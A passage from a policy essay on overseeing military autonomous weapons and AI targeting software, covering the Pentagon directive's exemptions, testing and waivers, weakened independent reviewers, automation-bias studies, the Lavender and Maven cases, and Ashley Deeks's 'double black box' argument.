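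Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, and weapons such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that select equipment ("materiel") as targets, so a ship's Phalanx gun firing at incoming missiles can go through ordinary procurement, while an automatic gun that fired at people approaching a base would need the senior review.

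Exempting a gun that has only seconds to stop a missile is reasonable. But the exemptions may cover a growing share of autonomous weapons, because cheap drones have made every base and vehicle a target, and a supervised weapon that shoots drones down can qualify. The Pentagon also wants to buy such weapons quickly. In a memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

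The service developing a weapon must decide whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before development and again before fielding, and it can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. However, the directive does not require anyone outside the programme to confirm the decision. If a service wrongly classes its weapon as exempt, the three senior officials may never hear of it.

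This may help explain why the senior review seems to have taken place so rarely. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. The services may also have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions, for instance by having an operator pick each target. In that case the requirement would have restrained the services even though no review took place. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. When reporters asked again in 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

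### What testing has to show

Every weapon the directive covers must pass tests, even if it is exempt from senior review. Engineers check that the hardware and software meet their specification and do what the users need. Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. Tests of the radar-hunting missile would involve decoys, jamming and crews who switch off their radars when they detect it approaching.

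The missile must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or signal an operator for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. If the missile uses AI, testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

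The directive does not specify how often such a weapon may go wrong. It aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which the glossary explains as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the commander did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The glossary adds that minimising failure does not mean never attacking. If the missile mistook an airport's weather radar for a military one in one attack out of a hundred, nobody could tell from the directive whether it should pass. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds, and an outsider would need to see those thresholds and the test results to know how demanding the tests were.

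### Two approvals and a waiver

The missile needs approval twice, from three officials each time. All three must agree, so any of them can block it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
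| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The equipment, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Risk of harm | The design and intended use take account of people and objects that are not targets | Safety features are in place, and someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings |
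| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The early approval gives the officials a chance to object while changing the design is still cheap. By the later approval, the Army may have spent years and a great deal of money on the missile, and refusing it would be much harder. Under the directive, "fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the Army would need the later approval even to send the missile to war as an experiment.

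The directive lets any of the four officials named in the table ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The rules on testing and legal review would still apply, because they are in other parts of the directive, but the senior officials would no longer have to verify that anyone had followed them. The directive does not define urgent military need or set an expiry date for waivers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) is stricter about a different kind of waiver. It gives an agency at most a year to keep using an AI supplier it would otherwise have to drop, and requires the agency to report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

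Some power to waive these checks is defensible, because soldiers under attack may need a weapon before a committee can meet. But the armed forces can most easily claim urgency during a war, which is also when they will use a faulty weapon most. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, which at least gives an outsider a chance to question the claim.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

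At both stages the officials must verify that the weapon allows the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that American policy requires. A government white paper from 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. For example, a crew in the open ocean might reasonably set a gun to fire at anything that approaches fast enough, but setting the same gun that way beside a busy airport would be reckless.

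The decision to deploy the weapon can satisfy the phrase as long as a human has first assessed the surroundings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A person does not have to approve each attack.

Pentagon statements sometimes suggest a stricter rule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true of the weapons the United States has used so far, but the directive does not guarantee it and sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack with no human in the loop. A legislator who relied on the statement would think the existing rule much stricter than it is.

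The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An official who thinks a weapon leaves too little to its operator therefore cannot cite a clear limit that it breaches. The directive's other requirements help somewhat, because a weapon with confusing controls should fail under any reading of the phrase. But they do not settle how much a single human decision may cover. A missile that searches ten square kilometres of desert for twenty minutes and one that searches a whole province for two days could both satisfy the wording, as long as the commander intended that search. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would be more specific, requiring human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and records of how it selected its targets.

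### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol and so is not bound by Article 36, but it has reviewed the legality of weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires a legal review of every weapon it covers, including those exempt from senior approval.

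A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The reviewer then applies the general prohibitions. A weapon is unlawful if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, or if it is indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The Protocol also forbids weapons that are intended or expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it.

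Autonomous weapons are harder for a lawyer to review. With a rifle, the soldier applies the rules of distinction and proportionality before each shot, so the reviewer can largely leave them aside. In a radar-hunting missile, the software makes part of that decision, so the reviewer has to ask how well it recognises the right radar in the places where the Army will use it. The reviewer may well find the missile lawful over a desert but unlawful over a town. That restriction protects the people in the town only if the orders of the commander who launches the missile include it.

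More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but outsiders have identified formal review procedures in only about twenty of them. Others may review weapons informally or trust the country that sold them the weapon. Trusting the seller does not satisfy Article 36, which applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that build them.

International law does not oblige states to publish the findings of their weapons reviews, and they seldom do. A review may describe what a weapon can do and where it fails, which an enemy would want to know, and it may contain the manufacturer's trade secrets. Governments also treat it as legal advice, and a candid warning from their own lawyers could help someone who later sued them. These are good reasons to withhold test data, but weaker ones for hiding the fact that a review took place, its conclusion, or a condition such as a ban on using the weapon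 over towns. A legislature needs at least that information to judge whether a review was careful or a formality.

Learning software also makes a one-time review less reliable, because the weapon soldiers use may differ from the one lawyers examined. Engineers can change what a machine-learning system does by retraining it on new data, and a lawyer can't read the result like a new instruction manual. The directive requires legal review of modifications and fresh testing of software changes. It also requires new senior approval if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

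Yet the directive also calls for engineers to be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, and in a war they would do so constantly. If they retrained the missile every week to keep up with changes in enemy radars, someone would have to decide each time whether the latest version differed substantially from the approved one. Applying that test strictly would keep grounding the missile while officials reviewed it again, but applying it leniently could let small changes add up to a large one under the original approval, without a lawyer ever examining the new software.

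The lawyers could approve a range of behaviour instead of a particular version. Automated tests could then check each update, and any update that fell outside the range would go back to the lawyers. The directive already calls for automated testing tools and continued monitoring, so this would not be a major change. But the legal review would then depend heavily on the people who design and run the tests.

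### How independent the reviewers are

All the officials who approve a weapon serve under the defence secretary, as does the deputy who can waive their review. If the secretary is determined to have the weapon, they have little reason to block it. Congress has therefore given some other officials in the department some protection, so that they can report unwelcome findings. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the staff of one of these protected officials' offices and dismissed the heads of others.

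Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the managers of a weapons programme have an interest in it passing its tests. The director reports to both the secretary and Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic testing, judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them, and can order more tests when software changes. It has no vote on whether to field a weapon, so it relies on others to act on its findings.

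In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons deliveries. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The fiscal 2027 budget request would go further, cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

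Hegseth is right that testing can be slow and that duplicated tests protect nobody. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that the Pentagon considers modernising its tests crucial to getting weapons to soldiers faster. But autonomous weapons add to the testers' work, because each significant change to the software may need another round of tests. An office with half the staff will have to watch fewer tests or look at each one less closely unless better tools make up for the lost staff, and nobody outside the Pentagon has shown that they will.

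In February 2025 Hegseth also announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general, the most senior uniformed lawyers in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Their offices advise commanders on the laws of war and review new weapons, and federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with their independent advice. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Critics replied that military lawyers are supposed to block orders and weapons they find unlawful.

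A new defence secretary can reasonably want advisers he trusts, and some lawyers are more cautious than the law requires. But the officers who took over knew why their predecessors had gone. Any effect on weapon reviews would be hard to detect, because the reviews are secret and a lawyer can soften an opinion without recording the change. There is no public evidence that any lawyer has done so.

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. The Pentagon's inspector general can audit the officials who approve weapons, for example by checking whether the services honestly documented their exemptions from senior review. The White House cited "changing priorities" for the dismissals, and government lawyers argued that the president may remove such officials at will. The law required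 him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken this law, but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Reorganisation can also affect independence. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer advises the secretary on AI in weapons and has a representative in the working group that supports the senior review. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, to whom this office had reported directly, placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI. The under secretary, who is one of the officials who decide whether to develop an autonomous weapon, is now the superior of the AI specialists who might advise against it.

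Other checks have been neglected. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO audit covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Senior officials must verify that a weapon using AI is consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI before they approve it, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that began before the change of administration. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (NPR, 2026), which covers the same audit, reports that officials admitted AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines.

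The administration has a democratic argument for keeping reviewers under firm control. The White House memorandum attributes public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process down to the people who carry out a mission. Voters can punish a president who buys bad weapons, whereas nobody elected the testers and lawyers. But voters must first learn that the weapons are bad, and the testers and lawyers are best placed to discover this. A president who can dismiss them for unwelcome findings therefore also controls much of the information the public could use to judge him.

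### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The same memorandum, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, required the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive has never before been on a fixed revision cycle. The 2023 version came just over ten years after the original. Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) reported that the Pentagon used that update to take account of advances in AI, create the working group and clarify which office does what.

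The memorandum gives two main reasons for moving faster: earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and rivals were deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also claims that AI can spare civilians by making operations more precise. It still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and officials must draw up standard testing methods and plan a test range for national security uses of AI. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement is useful, but it differs from human judgment over the use of force, a phrase the memorandum does not use.

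A week later the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that a hasty revision of the directive could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A faulty autonomous weapon can kill the soldiers who deploy it, and this concern may matter more in Washington than the safety of foreign civilians. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* accepts that the directive's terms need updating but opposes replacing them.

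The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. In early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version, and nobody outside the government could say what would change. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. In 2023, by contrast, the Pentagon announced its update on the day it took effect and presented it as evidence of transparency.

When a new version appears, its definitions and exemptions will deserve as much attention as its statements of principle. The Pentagon could keep the phrase about human judgment and both rounds of approval, yet exempt many more weapons by removing the word "materiel" from the defensive exemptions. An automatic gun that fires at people approaching a base could then enter service without needing approval from any of the three senior officials.

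## What an operator's approval of a strike is worth to an overseer

Armed forces often answer questions about the targeting software they use by saying that a human approves every strike. This may be true, but a person can approve a target without examining it.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are mistakes. If operators approve all 1,000, an approved target is 90 per cent likely to be correct, the same as if nobody had looked at it. Now suppose they reject 80 of the 100 mistakes and, out of caution, 45 of the 900 correct targets. They approve 875 targets, of which 855, or about 98 per cent, are correct. Approval is informative in the second case because the operators rejected mistakes at a higher rate than correct targets. An overseer who knows only that a human approved each target cannot tell which case applies.

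### What an operator needs

Operators need time to decide, and some proposals would set a legal minimum. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that they gain little after about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who have to see where the other cars are. An operator judging proportionality has to know who is in a building, and five more seconds of looking at a screen will rarely settle that. ARI itself says the five seconds are necessary for oversight but don't guarantee it.

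More time helps only if the operator has something to check the recommendation against. If software marks a house because a militant's phone was there, an operator who only rereads the phone record will probably agree with the software. Drone footage or a second source could show that the phone now belongs to someone else.

Training matters because operators need to know where the software tends to fail. In early tests, the US military's Maven system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). An analyst who knew this would check much more carefully when the system reported a tank in snow.

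Operators must also be able to refuse a strike, which depends on their equipment as well as their courage. In the first of the 2003 Patriot accidents that ARI describes, a missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft when the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The US Army then told crews to keep launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone took a deliberate step. In a later incident, an officer unknowingly gave approval to fire by ordering the launchers to be made ready. The officer meant only to prepare them, but the system fired automatically at another friendly aircraft. Even with well-designed controls, an operator who expects a reprimand for slowing the campaign may not feel free to refuse.

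### How readily people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which some features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

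Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make an operator more likely to defer to it, although the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

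These figures combine people who accepted good advice with people who accepted bad advice, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to accept help.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished good AI advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

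This is encouraging evidence that future officers do not simply obey a machine, but it does not establish that military training is the reason. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although they still deferred less after the researchers adjusted for both differences. The civilians also took part three years before the cadets, when chatbots were not yet familiar.

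Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, according to the study. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds in the calculation suggests that it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had no reason to change it. Still, rejecting correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

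Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. A well-trained officer ought to trust a tested adviser more, but this makes the officer's judgement depend on the quality of the testing. If the Pentagon's testers have missed a fault, a good operator may trust the faulty system because of its test record.

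The experiment was also easier than a real review because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst working through a list of targets sees the software's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree. Participants had no commander waiting and didn't have to review hundreds of cases in a shift, but they also knew that no one would die if they were careless. The results show that people sometimes follow bad advice they could have checked, but they can't be used to estimate how often operators do so in war.

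### Whether distance dulls judgement

Some ethicists of technology argue that operators who kill through a screen cannot fully grasp what they are doing. On this view, a person is responsible for a decision only if they made it freely and knew, or should have known, its consequences. Screens show people as blips, which makes it easier to stop thinking of them as human. Psychologists call the resulting loss of guilt and self-restraint "moral disengagement". One young drone pilot compared the work to a video game.

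These ethicists expect the problem to get worse. Designers may simplify the images to spare crews distress. Software that warns of unlawful attacks may encourage operators to leave moral judgement to the machine. Faster operations may leave operators no time to question the simplified images. The ethicists conclude that nobody could then reasonably hold the operators responsible for the deaths.

But there is also evidence that drone crews are not detached and do not mistake the war for a game. Accounts from the 2000s describe Predator crews who were emotionally exhausted and had strained family lives. Some had watched massacres they could not prevent, or had seen civilians die in their own strikes. Distance may even improve conduct, because it removes the fear of being killed. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, those who were stressed, angry or mourning a colleague were more likely to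 say that they had mistreated civilians.

Nobody can tell from a few interviews how common either reaction is. The argument about disengagement seems weakest for a crew that has watched a family's house for hours, and stronger for an analyst who approves a name or a symbol on a map. An overseer examining a strike should therefore find out what the person who approved it could see.

### The dispute over Lavender

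The best-known account of hurried approvals concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, relied on six Israeli intelligence officials. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), Lavender marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, and early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. The military had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

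John reported for CNN, in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*, that the officials also said the tool was known to have a 10 per cent error rate. If most of the people it wrongly marked were men, checking the target's sex would have caught few of the mistakes, and the operator's approval would have added almost nothing to the software's output.

Israel's military, the IDF, denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Its procedures also require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm before each strike.

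Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts partly consistent. The software may well have gathered information much as a search engine does. The accounts differ on how carefully people examined the results before passing them to the team that carried out the strike.

Other evidence on this is mixed. The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said it was "not feasible at all" for people to check each target the software produced. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the first reports were probably wrong to say operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't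 fully test the claims without access to the systems.

The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own work, so it may not be the average for the whole military. But the military's reply mostly describes its rules, which analysts can break or follow perfunctorily. Records of how long each review took, what the analyst opened and how many targets analysts rejected would do much to settle the question.

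If commanders' standards were the main problem, longer reviews would only partly solve it. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence lets more people onto the list, including more who do not belong there, before any analyst begins work. An overseer would need to know who set that level and when and why they changed it.

### The pace of targeting in Iran

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the question of review time on a larger scale. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. In a sworn declaration that June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said US forces had used Maven, with help from xAI's chatbot Grok, in attacks on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Just Security reports these figures and also cites the monitoring group Airwars, which counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets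 in 40 days, or 425 a day. It cautions that nobody can be certain AI made this pace possible, although American commanders say AI helps them act faster.

A large number of targets does not by itself prove that the reviews were careless, because there may have been many reviewers. Giving each of 1,000 targets 30 minutes of one person's attention takes 500 hours of work, which about 42 people could do in 24 hours if each worked one 12-hour shift. The table shows how the number of reviewers needed changes with the time spent on each target.

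| Review of each target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed, each working one 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds by one person | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes by one person | 83 | 7 |
| 30 minutes by one person | 500 | 42 |
| 30 minutes by each of two people | 1,000 | 84 |
| 2 hours by one person | 2,000 | 167 |

These figures are minimums, because nobody reviews targets for twelve hours without a break. With eight productive hours in a shift, the 30-minute review would take 63 people instead of 42. If all 1,000 targets had to be ready within six hours, reviewing them for 30 minutes each would take at least 84 people working at once.

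Even so, a large military could find 63 trained reviewers for a major war. A commander who says there was no time to examine each target may mean that there were too few reviewers. Software can encourage understaffing by making a small staff look sufficient. Kahn and colleagues report that, using Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes if they did nothing else.

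If one senior officer has to approve all 1,000 targets, more staff would not reduce the number of approvals, which would take almost 17 hours at one minute each. The officer must either delegate some decisions or rely on what subordinates have found. If the officer relies on their findings, the subordinates' review matters more than the officer's approval.

Planners can review fixed targets such as air bases months before a war, which spreads out the work. But a building's use may change, so someone has to check again shortly before the strike. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack on a school in Minab.

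An overseer should ask for the number of targets and reviewers on each shift, and for the full range of review times, because an average can mislead. If 900 targets receive one minute each and 100 receive nearly five hours each, the average is 30 minutes. The overseer also needs to know what evidence reviewers had besides the software's recommendation, how often they rejected targets, and whether anyone attacked those targets anyway.

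A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, since the software may be very accurate or the operators inattentive. The military could test the operators by planting false targets among the real ones, with safeguards to prevent an actual attack, and counting how many they catch. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The test would directly estimate the share of mistakes that operators reject, which is the figure that matters most in the example at the start of this section.

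Just Security notes that the military AI bills introduced in the US Senate in 2026 do not settle how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

### Oversight before, during and after use

An operator approves a strike late in a process that other people have shaped. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, argues that regulators focus too much on the start of a war and the attack on a target, and that autonomous weapons will act too fast for controls at those two moments to be enough.

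Researchers who studied the Dutch armed forces have proposed a broader framework that divides oversight into three periods (before, during and after a weapon's use) and three levels. The technical level is the weapon itself, the socio-technical level is the people working with it, and the governance level is the institutions that supervise them. The table gives examples of the controls the researchers found in the Netherlands.

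| Level | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The military's targeting process | A review of the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement and limits on the area | A forward air controller's control over the release of weapons | A report on each use of a weapon, sent through the military police to prosecutors |
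| Technical | The setting that determines how freely a weapon may fire | Guidance that corrects some missiles in flight | An assessment of the damage |

Every box contains something, but the researchers found two gaps. First, the military runs the targeting process, so no independent institution monitors weapons while they are being used. The second gap arises with autonomous weapons, because operators no longer control the weapon's particular actions after launch.

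The first gap also weakens later reviews, which have to rely heavily on the military's own account when there is no independent record of the attack. The researchers add that the lessons of a review often don't reach the next mandate, partly because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government conducts the review.

It would be hard to close the first gap by putting an outsider in the operations room with the power to stop attacks, because that person would in effect join the chain of command and share responsibility for its decisions. It would be more practical to give a cleared inspector the previous day's records of review times, rejections and staffing. The inspector would see the records too late to prevent the strikes they cover, but could warn a minister or a legislature during the campaign that targets were arriving faster than people could examine them.

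For an autonomous weapon, there may be no approval of individual targets to record. The inspector would instead have to examine the limits the commander set at launch and what the commander knew at the time about civilians in the area.

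## How secrecy and opaque software keep overseers uninformed

An inspector reviewing military strikes needs access to the records and enough skill to understand the software used. Few overseers have both. Governments classify military operations, so people without clearance cannot see the records. Even inspectors with clearance may be unable to find out why machine-learning software picked one building rather than another, because its designers often cannot explain the choice themselves.

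### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council, examines the combination of secrecy and opaque software in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. She compares government secrecy to a black box into which agencies are now placing AI systems that are black boxes themselves.

In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast interview about the book, Deeks argues that secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials acted lawfully and competently, to hold them to account, and to make them justify their decisions. She focuses on these four values because people who disagree about whether a government should build a weapon may still agree on how it should decide. Secrecy also keeps information from people inside the government. For example, a Justice Department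 lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets would not learn about a counter-terrorism operation.

The software is opaque because a neural network learns from examples by adjusting a vast number of numerical values. No single value holds what it has learned about tanks or militants, so an investigator cannot point to the one that made it mark a particular truck. Some systems can generate explanations for their answers, but Deeks warns that these may be made up. Her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, replied that people also invent reasons for what they do. Deeks agreed, but said that a congressional committee can keep questioning a cabinet secretary whose answers seem unreasonable, which might be harder with a machine.

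Even software that anyone can read may contain decisions that nobody outside the project knows about. Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would detect speeding in real driving data. One group had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent, while a third received detailed specifications. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. The programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted, whether two offences a few miles apart were really one, and whether the weather mattered. The rule of proportionality is much less precise than a speed limit, so overseers who are assured that targeting software follows the laws of war still don't know which interpretation its designers chose.

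Civil liberties lawyer Faiza Patel reviews the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) and discusses the consequences for Congress and government lawyers. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), an account of a lecture by Deeks, also covers the courts. The table shows how secrecy and opaque software weaken each check.

| Overseer | Effect of secrecy | Effect of opaque software |
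|---|---|---|
| Congress | Members depend on the executive for information | They may not know that software contributed to a failure, and so which incidents to investigate |
| Courts | Judges wait for someone to bring a case, and defer to the executive on national security | Judges without technical training have to assess how a system reached its answer |
| Government lawyers | They see only the operations for which they have clearance | They struggle to trace the data that shaped a system, especially if a contractor trained it |

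Deeks looks first to Congress, which can investigate the executive branch and withhold its funding. She proposes a law modelled on the one for covert action. It would require the president to personally approve high-risk uses of AI, after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and then to tell Congress. In an earlier article, Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent expert staff. Within the executive branch, several agencies would jointly review high-risk tools, and lawyers would advise before anyone built or bought them. Foreign allies could help, since they may see American systems during joint operations and can withhold cooperation.

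### What her critics dispute

Rozenshtein objected that these remedies deal with the secrecy but not the software. A committee might learn in a closed hearing that a system exists and has a low error rate, yet nobody could tell it why the system had authorised a particular missile. Deeks conceded that Congress probably can't examine the software's reasoning directly, but argued that officials who expect to be asked about that reasoning would have an incentive to obtain systems that give explanations. Congress could also, Deeks added, withhold money for a system until it reached a certain level of accuracy.

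Threatening to cut off money is more promising than demanding explanations, because an agency could meet that demand with a system that invents plausible ones. A legislator can object that a model has twice led to the bombing of the wrong village without knowing how the model works, but only if someone tells the legislator about both bombings and the software's part in them. Rozenshtein also doubted that Congress would slow anything down while both parties believe the United States is in an AI race with China, and Deeks accepted that it might not.

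Patel points out that laws requiring the executive to notify Congress are written for separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation. A system that supports commanders on the battlefield may run day and night, so Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs it should be told about. Deeks calls for "radical transparency", in which the military would explain publicly how it tests its data and trains people not to defer to machines, but Patel fears that these explanations could be boilerplate.

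One of Patel's proposals has since lost its legal basis. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list each year the AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, and Patel wanted them to publish unclassified summaries. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The new memorandum orders a policy with reporting requirements, which might restore some kind of list, but also provides for a classified annex.

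At a September 2025 panel on the book, the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. This is a fair question, since Congress has never been able to inspect an informer's mind either. But a lying informer can corrupt only the operations that rely on him, while a fault in a widely used model can produce the same mistake wherever similar data appear. According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, Lederman also said that intelligence officials must now give the president what he wants or be fired, so government lawyers cannot act as a check. If he is right, Deeks's internal reviews would do little under such a president.

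### Opening the files later

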